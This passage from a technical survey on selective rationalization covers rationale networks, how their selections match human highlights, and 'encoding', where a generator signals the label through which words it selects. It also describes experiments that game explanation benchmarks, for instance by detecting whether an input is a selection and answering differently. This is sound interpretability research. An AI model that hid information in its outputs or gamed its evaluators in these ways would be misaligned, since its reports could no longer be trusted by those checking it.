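The score multiplies a term for accurate prediction by a term for short, contiguous rationales. Adding the terms would give the same score to a pair with a prediction loss of 0 and a penalty of 1 as to a pair with 0.5 for each. Multiplying them gives the first pair a score of zero and the second a much better one. The search does not need gradients for the generator, so it can use an ordinary yes-or-no mask throughout.

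On artificial strings of 20 letters, GenSPP found the letters that determined the class with an F1 of 76.0%, compared with 65.7% for the best of four other rationale networks. On social media posts labelled for hate speech, its F1 was higher (42.6% versus 36.2%), but its classification score was lower (69.7% versus 73.9%). GenSPP also recovered when its initial population included a generator that Ruggeri and Signorelli had deliberately trained to signal the label with the first word. It still reached 42.8%, while the other models scored between 7% and 34% after a similar start.

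GenSPP selected fewer than one word per post on average, because it learned to select nothing from harmless posts. Ruggeri and Signorelli regard this as useful flexibility. But the predictor can infer the label from an empty rationale, so its accuracy is no longer evidence that the selected words are informative.

The other drawback is computing time. A run on the posts took 78 minutes, compared with about 4 for the other models, even though the networks were small and the posts had at most 30 tokens. Ruggeri and Signorelli did not test the beer and hotel reviews, so there is no direct comparison with A2R or DR. They left the reviews out partly because they found overlap between the training and test data. It is also unclear whether the search would work on networks with millions of parameters.

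### Optimising a mask for one text

The generator is also unnecessary if a program can search for the best mask for each text separately. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, do this with a trained BERT classifier whose parameters stay fixed. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and mixes the word's vector *x* with the vector *b* of a padding token, a meaningless filler that the classifier has learned to ignore:

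*x̃* = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · *b*

Gradient descent adjusts the mask while the classifier stays fixed. The objective rewards a high score for the chosen class on the masked text and a low score on the rest of the text, and it penalises large selections. Each word's weight also affects its neighbours, which favours whole phrases. Interlocking cannot occur because the classifier never adapts to the selection.

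On film reviews, MaRC agreed with human annotations better than nine other post-hoc methods and settings, with an F1 of 47.3% against at most 43.6% for the others. Brinner and Zarrieß did not compare it with rationale networks, so the result does not show that a generator is unnecessary for finding good rationales. Like L2X, MaRC explains an existing model that reads the whole text, so it also lacks the guarantee about unselected words. The masks also create inputs unlike the classifier's training data, and neural networks can behave unpredictably on such inputs. Brinner and Zarrieß add noise during the optimisation to reduce this problem.

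MaRC is also slow to use. It typically needs hundreds of passes through the classifier to produce one rationale, which takes two to three minutes with BERT. A trained generator needs only one pass per review.

### Why pretrained language models made matters worse

In the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, RNP's F1 on beer appearance at about 10% sparsity is 48.8% with recurrent networks and 20.0% with BERT. Researchers had expected BERT and similar models to select better rationales, because these models learn from large amounts of text before they train on a particular task and usually classify text better than small recurrent networks do.

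The size of this drop is uncertain because Liu and colleagues ran the recurrent version themselves but took the BERT score from an earlier paper, which may have used a different version of the reviews. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, attribute a score of 25.2% to the same earlier paper and list it alongside 23.6% for recurrent networks. Their comparison uses the original reviews, in which the ratings are strongly correlated. BERT did worse on aroma in that comparison but slightly better on appearance and palate.

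The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues has stronger evidence of a drop. It reports these F1 scores for appearance on the less correlated reviews. FR is a rationale network whose generator and predictor share an encoder, the part that turns words into vectors. ELECTRA is another pretrained language model.

| Method | Recurrent networks | ELECTRA | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
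| FR | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| DR | 84.5 | 87.2 | 85.0 |

A model that randomly selected as many words as people marked would score about 18%, and RNP with a pretrained model appears to do no better.

Yuan and Yu attribute the problem mainly to what they call token homogeneity. Each layer of BERT mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, and by the last layer the vectors have become similar. The generator then cannot easily distinguish relevant words from irrelevant ones, while the predictor is powerful enough to fit the labels anyway. To measure the similarity, they added up the variances of the vectors' components across the words of a text. In six pretrained models, the total was much lower at the final layer than at the others. This suggests homogeneity, but the total also falls if all the vectors get shorter, which would not make the words harder to distinguish.

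They also counted how often RNP predicted the right label from a nearly meaningless rationale, meaning one that had little overlap with the marked words and was at least 30% punctuation and function words such as articles and pronouns. This happened in 47.7% of the aroma test reviews with BERT, and much less often with recurrent networks.

Their remedy, PLMR, divides one BERT model into two parts. The first seven of its twelve layers form the generator, which makes its selection before the vectors become too similar, and the remaining layers form the predictor. The last two generator layers also discard irrelevant words in stages. During training, the predictor learns from the full text as well as from the rationale, with a penalty if the rationale gives the higher loss. On the correlated beer reviews at 10% sparsity, the F1 scores were:

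| Aspect | RNP with BERT | PLMR without the full-text training | PLMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 25.2 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| Aroma | 32.0 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| Palate | 29.7 | 47.1 | 50.2 |

Most of the gain remains without the full-text training, which supports the view that the generator was the main problem. But DR also works well with BERT, and it changes only the predictor's learning rate. Good selection is therefore possible even with similar vectors, and a predictor that adapts too fast is probably a large part of the cause. Jain and colleagues also suggest that replacing word vectors with zeros may disrupt training in models like BERT, especially if the lower layers stay fixed.

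PLMR may also weaken the guarantee that unselected words don't affect the prediction. Yuan and Yu write the predictor's input as the selected words alone, but BERT's later layers normally take the output of its earlier layers, where each word's vector already contains information about its context. If the predictor receives those vectors, masking a word removes its own vector but not the information about it in other words' vectors.

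The problem did not return with larger versions of these models. On appearance, with about 20% of the text selected, PLMR's F1 was 89.0% with BERT's standard version and 88.3% with a version twice as deep, and the results for ELECTRA and RoBERTa were similar. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues also compared their rationale networks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with about 8 billion parameters. Their much smaller networks produced comparable and sometimes better rationales. But that Llama model is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well those would select rationales.

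## When does the most informative text match the text people would point to?

The MMI criterion does not use human judgement, yet researchers grade its selections against words that people marked. The argument that the selected and marked words should match has three premises. *C* denotes the words that people would give as the reason for a label.

1. People assign the label by reading *C*, so the rest of the text tells a reader of *C* nothing more about the label: *P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *C*).
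2. *C* is short and contiguous enough to count as a rationale.
3. No other selection within the same limits carries as much information about the label.

If people decide from *C* alone, then *I*(*Y*; *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*), which is the most information about *Y* that any part of the text can carry. If no other permitted selection reaches this maximum, the criterion selects *C*.

Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that other text is correlated with the label only through the words the annotators looked at. Their example is a reputable brand whose beers tend to both look and taste good. Suppose half the beers have such a brand, comments on look and comments on taste each match the brand's reputation 90% of the time, and the label for look matches the comments on look 90% of the time. Comments on taste then match the look label 75.6% of the time. The comments on look carry 0.53 bits about the label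 and those on taste only 0.20 bits, so the criterion correctly selects the comments on look.

This argument applies only to the complete reason. A 10% limit excludes almost half of the marked words in the appearance reviews, and part of the real reason can be less informative than a misleading cue.

### Short reviews that break the argument

Suppose a review reads "Gorgeous colour. Beautiful to look at. Stunning in the glass. Faint smell of malt." A person asked to mark the evidence about appearance would mark the first three sentences, which contain ten words. If any one of those sentences is enough to determine the label, a model penalized for each word it selects should select only "Gorgeous colour". Its precision is then 100%, but its recall is 20% and its F1 is 33%, even though this is the correct selection under the criterion.

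Repetition does not always have this effect. Suppose each of the three sentences is an independent sign of the label that is right 90% of the time. One sentence carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and all three together carry 0.86, so a generator allowed to select that much text would select them all. The mismatch is largest when one sentence already removes all doubt about the label.

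A second review reads, "The smell is awful. The look is no better." Most people would mark the second sentence as the reason for a low look rating. But that sentence only compares the look to the smell, so a reader also needs the word "awful" from the first sentence to know how bad the look is. "Awful" is the most informative single word, yet people would leave it out because it describes the smell.

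Real annotations contain the same problem. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a fact-checking example in which the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotators didn't mark the album's title, so a reader who sees only the marked words can't tell what came out that year. When a model received only those words, its confidence in its original answer fell by more than 99 percentage points.

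Annotation rules can also cause a mismatch between the most informative text and the text people highlight. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the label records whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. According to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators could highlight only words in the second sentence when the label was "neither". But that label depends on how the two sentences relate, so words from the second sentence alone can't contain the whole reason for it.

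The third review is "Dark brown with a tan head. Best thing I've drunk all year", with five stars for look. The reviewer chose the stars after seeing the beer, but the description of its look is neutral. Suppose the words about look make a good rating 80% likely, and the overall verdict is an independent sign that is right 75% of the time. A favourable verdict raises the probability to 92%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 57%. The verdict is informative even to someone who has read everything the review says about look, because the beer influenced both the rating and the verdict.

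McAuley and colleagues found signs of this when they tried to recover missing ratings from beer reviews and similar data. They had to model how the aspects relate to one another as well as separate the text on each aspect.

Finally, some labels depend on the absence of something from the text, so no selection of words can be the reason for them. In WikiAttack, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors, annotators highlighted personal attacks. They marked about 35% of the words in comments labelled as attacks and under 5% in the others, since a harmless comment has nothing to highlight.

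### How the beer reviews were made easier

Lei and colleagues reported sentence-level precision of up to 96% in 2016, but they had first prepared the data in a way that made the argument's third premise much more likely to hold. In the original reviews, the average correlation between ratings was 63.5%. As a rough guide, two evenly split good-or-bad labels with that correlation would agree 82% of the time. A sentence that fully revealed the smell label would carry 0.31 bits of information about the look label, and a vague remark about the look could easily carry less.

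Lei and colleagues built the less correlated subsets to address this problem. They stopped adding reviews to a subset when the correlation within it began to rise sharply, so each one holds only 5% to 6% of the collection. In these reviews, praise for the smell is much weaker evidence about the look, so a model has to find text about the look itself.

Lei and colleagues dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating was the highest of any pair, at 79.1%, and stayed above 50% after the selection. The published results therefore cover only the three aspects for which the preparation worked. They acknowledge that they chose tasks with little ambiguity about what counts as a rationale.

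It is harder to say how much of the success came from the preparation, because they do not report precision without it. Later results conflict. RNP did badly on correlated ratings in Chang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, but in two papers by Liu and colleagues it did almost as well on the original reviews as on the less correlated ones, with F1 scores of 55.8% and 56.8%, averaged over three aspects and three lengths. Those two papers used different numbers of runs, so the small gap is only suggestive.

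The pub reviews that McAuley and colleagues collected from the same website might have been a more natural test, although there were just 18,350 of them. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.29, and price ratings even went down as food and service ratings went up.

### Seven other tasks

The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues allows a broader check because nobody filtered its datasets to suit rationale networks. Besides film reviews and e-SNLI, it covers medical trials (Evidence Inference), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), fact-checking (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and commonsense questions (CoS-E). They trained a rebuilt RNP on the labels alone, then with the human marks as extra supervision for the generator. The table gives RNP's scores in per cent.

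| Task | Average length in tokens | Agreement between people, F1 | F1 with marks, labels only | F1 with marks, extra supervision | Label score, labels only | Label score, extra supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | – | 0 | 0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 61.7 | 0 | 0 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 79.9 | 32.2 | 28.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| FEVER | 327 | 87.1 | 0 | 23.4 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
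| MultiRC | 303 | 74.9 | 0 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| CoS-E | 28 | 65.4 | 0 | 33.1 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 79.9 | 37.9 | 69.2 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

When trained on labels alone, RNP found none of the marked words on five of the seven tasks. This result is mostly evidence about training. DeYoung and colleagues say that training with REINFORCE failed on MultiRC and CoS-E. On the two tasks with the longest texts, RNP scored zero even when it was trained with the marked words.

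On MultiRC, extra supervision raised agreement with people from zero to 45.6% but improved the label score by only 0.7 points. The label score changed by at most 1.4 points on any of the seven tasks. For these models at least, the goal of better prediction did little to push the generator toward the words that people marked.

On film reviews, the model without supervision agreed with people word by word slightly better than the supervised model did. DeYoung and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a phrase as correct only if its overlap with a marked phrase is more than half of the words the two phrases cover together. The model without supervision rarely matched the marked phrases by this measure, scoring 1.2% compared with 12.4% for the supervised model.

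Annotators' marks vary in completeness. Many annotators had to mark only enough evidence to justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller marks for some of the film reviews, questions and medical trials. They treat the marks in FEVER as more or less complete, while Carton and colleagues expect those marks to miss relevant evidence.

### Are the marked words enough for a model?

If people decide from the words they mark, a model should be able to predict the label from those words alone. Carton and colleagues tested this on four ERASER datasets, plus WikiAttack and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short extracts from film reviews. They scored sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in the model's confidence when it receives only the marked words, so a score of 1 means no loss of confidence.

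RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was the most accurate of their four classifiers. On five of the six datasets, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler methods. But removing the rationales hardly affected the simpler models' confidence either, so these models were probably insensitive to most changes in the text, and the higher sufficiency doesn't mean that they reasoned more like people.

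A model can also start with a strong preference for one answer. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the marked words with an empty input:

normalised sufficiency = (*S*(marked words) − *S*(empty input)) / (1 − *S*(empty input))

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.8 on the marked words and 0.7 on an empty input. The sufficiency score is then 0.9 for the marked words and 0.8 for the empty input. The normalised score is 0.5, because the marked words recover only half of the confidence that the full text adds over an empty input. On harmless WikiAttack comments, human rationales that had looked highly sufficient were barely better than an empty input after normalisation.

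A classifier trained on complete texts may also handle fragments badly. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" on it in the second. A person can see the contradiction from those words, but the model's confidence fell by 99.8 points when it received only the marked words. Carton and colleagues therefore also trained RoBERTa on the marked words from the start. This tests the premise better because it measures what a model can learn from those words.

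Retraining improved accuracy on the marked words in four of the six datasets. RoBERTa was more accurate on the marked words than on the full text in four datasets, either with or without retraining. Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales are good for prediction on FEVER, MultiRC and film reviews, mixed on e-SNLI, and poor on SST and WikiAttack.

The good results warrant some caution because an annotator who knows the label can reveal it by choosing what to mark. Under the e-SNLI rule, for example, highlights in the second sentence alone strongly suggest that the answer is "neither". Carton and colleagues suspect that differences in marking between the classes help explain the unusual e-SNLI results.

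They also removed marked words at random, a few at a time, to see how the rationales were built. On film reviews, SST and WikiAttack, the remaining marked words stayed sufficient even after many had been removed, and the rest of the text quickly became predictive again as words were returned to it. This indicates that the evidence is repeated, as in the "gorgeous colour" review. On MultiRC and e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly and the returned words were of little use by themselves, which indicates that the marked words depend on one another. Rationales for the first group of tasks should therefore be correct but cover too few of the marked words. For the second group, a tight length limit may cut a reason into useless pieces.

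*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested four small language models on six datasets and found that the sufficiency of human rationales depends heavily on the model. BERT was on average less confident of the correct label when it saw only the words people had marked than when it saw the full text, but ModernBERT, a newer version, was more confident. The same rationale can therefore seem insufficient for one model and better than the full text for another.

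More surprisingly, models were generally more accurate on the tenth of texts where their confidence fell most without the surrounding words than on the tenth where it fell least. The researchers had expected models to do better on texts whose marked words were sufficient. The gap was 62 points for BERT on an argument-detection task, after training that directed its attention to the marked words. ModernBERT had almost no gap on one task and a reversed gap of 7 points on another.

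Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding text, not how informative the rationale is. However, part of the pattern follows from how they calculate the score, which is the probability of the correct label given the full text minus its probability given the marked words. If a model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.2 on the full text, the score cannot exceed 0.2. A score above 0.5 is possible only if the model classified the full text correctly.

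The researchers also trained models to attend to the marked words, which on average improved classification in 27 of 56 combinations of model and task. Human reasons are evidently not always the most useful for a model. But for hate speech, the words marked by at least one annotator were more sufficient for all four models than the words marked by every annotator, which suggests that people mark too little. "The text people would point to" therefore depends on which people researchers ask and how they combine the answers.

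Tasks that require reasoning weaken the premise further. *ERASER*'s commonsense questions also come with explanations that people wrote in their own words. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) reports that models were 5% to 12% more accurate when given both the question and the explanation than when given the explanation alone. On e-SNLI the difference was only about 1%, probably because its annotators were told to write explanations that made sense on their own. Such explanations can add facts that are not in the text, so the result does not apply directly to selected words. Still, an answer that follows from combining several facts is unlikely to have a short, self-contained reason.

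### Asking a language model for the reason

A general-purpose language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it might name the words that people would choose. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the appendix to their 2025 paper. In one version, they showed it a positive and a negative review with their rationales and asked it for the rationale of a new review. In the other, they fine-tuned it on the labels alone. The table compares its F1 with that of FR trained with A2I, the addition to training that their paper proposes. FR selected about 10% of each review.

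| Aspect | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

The beer results with two examples are very poor. Liu and colleagues print one answer in which Llama was supposed to explain the rating for appearance. The expected rationale described an opaque orange beer with a creamy white head, but Llama quoted the reviewer's praise for the balance of styles, the aftertaste and the beer overall, none of which describes how the beer looks.

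Fine-tuning on labels raised F1 on appearance from 15.7% to 60.2%. This somewhat supports the alignment argument, since learning to predict the rating appears to have taught the model which text matters. But fine-tuning may also have made the answers tidier. When prompted with two examples, Llama sometimes added commentary, and Liu and colleagues had to use another language model to extract the rationale. On the hotel reviews, fine-tuning improved results for service but made them slightly worse for location and cleanliness.

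The comparison between Llama and FR is less even than it looks in the table, because Llama's selections had no length limit. On appearance, the fine-tuned Llama had a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 46.2%, so most of the words it chose were correct, but it chose too few. Its precision was higher than FR's on four of the six aspects. However, FR's F1 on appearance rises to 82.7% when FR may select 20% of the text.

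Llama also processes the whole review before it names any words, so without a mask there is no guarantee that its prediction used only those words. A close match with the words people marked would show that Llama can produce a plausible reason, but not that its prediction depended on that reason.

### What overlap with human marks can prove

For a rationale network, a high overlap shows that the predictor received the words that people marked, but not how it used them. In the beer reviews, people marked sentences by topic, so a program that selected exactly the sentences about appearance would have an F1 of 100% for that topic, even if it could not tell praise from criticism.

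Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. A model may have missed the reason, selected one of several equally good phrases, or found evidence that the annotators skipped. Carton and colleagues also point out that researchers are inconsistent when they treat human rationales as the gold standard and want rationales to be sufficient and comprehensive, because human rationales often fail those tests.

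Liu and colleagues answer that rationale networks are meant to explain the data. If the aim is to find what led annotators to choose a label, the natural standard is the text the annotators marked, whether or not another classifier finds it sufficient. The same choice comes up for other explanation methods. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right version of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features, depends on the application. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model used, while a biologist wants to know which features matter in nature. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates the importance of features from the data and a model's predictions without access to the model, so it can only aim to be true to the data.

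This is a good answer to the complaint that overlap does not measure faithfulness, but it assumes that the text people marked is what determined the label. That assumption is most believable when people assign the label from the text alone, as in fact-checking, and much less believable for beer reviews, where the rating also reflects what the reviewer saw in the glass. The answer also does not help a user who needs to know why a particular model made its prediction.

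A more direct test is to decide in advance what determines the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modify datasets so that they know which features determine the label, then check whether an explanation method finds them. They tested rationale models along with attention and saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its effect on the output, and found several deficiencies. This approach avoids disputes about what annotators meant, but a planted reason may be easier or harder to find than the reasons in ordinary writing.

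## Can the selection give away the label when the words do not?

In a rationale network, the predictor receives only the words in the rationale. But the generator reads the full text, so it can infer the label and encode it in which words it selects. The predictor can then output the correct label even though the selected words don't explain it.

### What the mask excludes

If *g* is the generator and *p* the predictor, the model's output is

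*ŷ* = *p*(*g*(*X*) ⊙ *X*)

The text *X* appears twice in this formula, once inside the mask *g*(*X*). The formula guarantees only that changing an unselected word cannot change the output as long as the mask stays the same. Changing the word may also change the mask, and therefore the output. Even if the model selects only the phrase about the ruby colour, the rating might have been different with "disgusting" in place of "delicious".

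Some influence of this kind is unavoidable, because the generator needs context to find the right passage. It becomes a problem when the generator's choice gives the predictor information about the label that the chosen words do not contain. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an extreme example, in which the generator selects only the first word of a text when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. The predictor can then get the label from the word's position alone. The selection is short and predicts the label perfectly, but it is worthless as an explanation. The paper calls this failure degeneration.

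RNP's loss does not discourage such a code. The 2016 penalty is 3 units for a single word at either end of a review and 10 for the six-word phrase about the ruby colour, so the code has a lower penalty than the real reason and predicts at least as well. Degeneration differs from interlocking, in which training misses the best solution, because the code may itself be the best solution as measured by the loss.

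According to the paper, any earlier model with a cooperating generator and predictor could degenerate if its generator were powerful enough to guess the label, though this is less likely with exact ratings than with two classes. In the paper's example, the swamp-water review, a generator that first predicted the label from the full text selected a full stop with "looks", and then "no" twice. The selection is not quite arbitrary, because both instances of "no" come from complaints about the beer.

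### Two bits and a choice

A smaller example separates the information in the words from the information in the choice. Suppose a text consists of two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either bit alone says nothing about the label, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or not. The model may show the predictor only one bit. It shows the first if the label is 0 and the second if the label is 1, with a dash in place of the hidden bit:

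| Text | Label | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 – |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 – |
| 0 1 | 1 | – 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 | – 0 |

The position of the dash reveals the label every time. If *W* stands for the value of the visible bit, the information that the predictor receives splits into two parts:

*I*(*Y*; *M*, *W*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *M*)

The mask provides 1 bit of information about the label, and the value of the bit it shows adds none. A rule that always showed the first bit would provide 0 bits in total. The MMI criterion gives the code the highest possible score when applied to the masked text that the predictor receives. The L2X proof avoids this result only by assuming that the choice of features carries no information of its own.

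Hiding the positions from the predictor would not solve the problem. Suppose the generator shows the 1 whenever the bits differ and picks a position at random when they match. Each position is then equally common under both labels, so the mask alone carries no information. But a visible 0 can only come from a matching pair, and a visible 1 comes from a differing pair two-thirds of the time. The predictor can therefore be right 75% of the time and receives 0.31 bits of information about the label, even though neither input bit is informative on its own. This information comes from the way the generator's choice of position depends on the bits' values.

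### One feature can be enough

In their first lemma, Jethani and colleagues prove how short such a code can be when a method trains a selector and a predictor together and penalises each additional feature. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution selects at most one feature.

The proof counts the masks that select at most one feature. An input with *D* features has *D* + 1 of them, including the empty mask. A 126-word review therefore has 127 such masks, while its label has two classes. The selector can assign a different mask to each class, and the predictor can learn which mask stands for which class. Selecting any extra word would raise the penalty without improving the prediction.

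A similar argument works when the input leaves the label uncertain. Each mask can then stand for a probability instead of a class. Selecting at most two words from a 126-word review allows 8,002 masks, enough to convey the probability of a good rating very precisely. This is still possible if the selection must be one unbroken phrase, since a 20-word phrase can start at 107 positions in the review.

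The lemma describes the best solution but does not show that training will find it. Jethani and colleagues tested this by training L2X to select one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. L2X's predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that received all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel could not identify ten digits that well, so the selector must have recognised the digit and signalled it through the pixel's location.

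Their second lemma states that, under a length penalty, the best solution leaves out every feature that only decides which others matter. In their medical example, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury, determines which image matters. Images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's prospects if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal, because the pain may have another cause. A jointly trained selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the appropriate image, and the predictor can infer which case applies from the kind of image it receives. Doctors who saw the selection would not learn from it that troponin had affected the prediction.

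Text can have the same structure. In a review that says "ignore what I wrote above about the colour", that instruction determines which sentence counts. A generator can use the instruction to select the right sentence, yet leave the instruction itself out of the selection.

### A predictor that never learned the code

Jethani and colleagues propose a test, EVAL-X, that gives the selections to a separate predictor. They train this evaluator on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature. Random masks carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the values of the features that remain. At the optimum, it gives the true probability of the label given any subset of features. If a selection works for the predictor trained with the selector but not for the evaluator, the selector and that predictor probably share a code.

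REAL-X uses the same idea for training. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, and its selector learns to choose features that help this predictor. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which keeps REAL-X's penalty and gradient estimator but trains the two networks jointly. They tested both along with L2X and INVASE, another joint method. The table gives percentage accuracy on the handwritten digits.

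| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

For L2X, the evaluator was about as accurate as random guessing among ten digits. BASE-X did much worse than REAL-X, so the advantage comes from separating the predictor rather than from a better optimiser. BASE-X's selections also looked like codes for the label, since it marked 1s and 7s by choosing a few pixels or none.

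Two features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast. First, for each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full model's. They therefore ran L2X with one pixel, where it could succeed only by encoding the label in the choice of pixel, so the result is weak evidence about L2X with longer selections. Second, the evaluator trained on images with about half the pixels present and would almost never have received just one, so its outputs for such images are extrapolations. REAL-X's accuracy also fell under EVAL-X, by 7 points, although both predictors had trained on random masks. Its selector may have learned to exploit quirks of the one predictor it trained with.

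On chest X-rays, L2X still appeared to encode the label in its selection, even though it selected ten patches. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which about half the patients had. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected patches were enough for a diagnosis, without knowing which method had produced which selection. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

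Jethani and colleagues tested the second lemma on the three artificial problems in which one number determined which others mattered. REAL-X selected that number every time. The joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, although the lemma implies that they should never do so. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a quota large enough to include the number. However, 3% to 11% of the numbers REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

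Each input in these problems had only eleven numbers, so Jethani and colleagues could check the evaluator, EVAL-X, by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. Compared with those models, EVAL-X underestimated how well the selections predicted the label by at most 0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it ranked the methods almost identically. This is reassuring for eleven features, but the check would be hard to extend to a review with more than a hundred words.

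### Selections that pass the test

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that a selection can reveal a decision and still pass EVAL-X. They used a BERT classifier of film reviews that was 92.5% accurate. After it classified a review, a program selected the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data. The program had access to the classifier's answer but to no information about how the classifier had reached it.

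| Words selected | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10 points from the classifier's accuracy as a sign of encoding, so selections of ten words or more passed. With direct access to the evaluator, even one word was enough, because the program could search the review for any word that made the evaluator give the desired answer.

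This code differs from the single pixel because the selected words do go with the label, so an evaluator that has never seen the code can still use them. But a review that praises the acting and criticises the plot contains both positive and negative words, and choosing only the negative ones reveals a verdict reached by weighing both. The test can show that the words are evidence for the label, but not that they led the classifier to its decision.

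Hsia and colleagues also manipulated the ERASER scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They added a detector that recognised whether an input was a full review, a selection or the text left over from one. The modified model made its usual predictions on full reviews, predicted the same label with certainty on selections and rejected that label on leftovers. For selections based on attention, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and the selected words were unchanged. Even random words scored better with the detector than any real method did without it. A high score alone cannot rule out this behaviour, though the experiment does not suggest that ordinary models behave this way.

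### A definition of encoding

Researchers had described codes mainly through examples until Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, proposed a general definition. Let *v* be a set of positions, *x*ᵥ the words at those positions, and *E*ᵥ an indicator that equals 1 if the rule selects exactly that set. The rule encodes if, for some selections that it actually makes,

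*P*(*Y* | *x*ᵥ = *a*, *E*ᵥ = 1) ≠ *P*(*Y* | *x*ᵥ = *a*)

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the words alone. The left-hand side also conditions on the rule having chosen them. In the two-bit example, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the first bit is 1. If the generator selects the first bit only when the label is 0, seeing that choice lowers the probability of label 1 from 1/2 to 0. Under the coin-toss rule, seeing the same choice raises the probability to 2/3. Both rules therefore encode, including the one whose mask carries no information on its own.

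A rule encodes only if the selected words leave some doubt about whether the rule would select them and resolving that doubt helps to predict the label. A rule that always selects the same positions never encodes. A rule also doesn't encode if the selected words show why it selected them, a case Puli and colleagues describe as "what you see is what you get".

They distinguish three forms of encoding:

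- In position-based encoding, the location carries the message. A program that explains diagnoses might select a patient's height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold.
- In prediction-based encoding, the rule first decides on the label and then selects a word that suggests it. If a review calls the film "not great" and the reviewer's day "terrible", the rule might select "terrible", because that word is the stronger sign of a bad review.
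- In marginal encoding, the rule leaves out a feature that decides which others matter, such as troponin.

The definition of encoding is strict. Suppose a generator selects the word "pleasant" only where it refers to colour, and leaves out "colour". The predictor can then infer from the selection what "pleasant" describes, which it could not learn from the word alone, so the rule encodes. Selecting "pleasant colour" would largely solve the problem, which is another reason to include context in a rationale. Since many reasonable selections encode a little under this definition, it is more useful to know how much a selection encodes than whether it does.

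Puli and colleagues measure the amount with the average mutual information between the label and *E*ᵥ, given the selected words. They call this quantity ENCODE-METER, and it is zero exactly when the rule does not encode. To rank explanations, they multiply it by a weight α and subtract it from the EVAL-X score, which is the average log probability that the words alone give to the true label:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · ENCODE-METER

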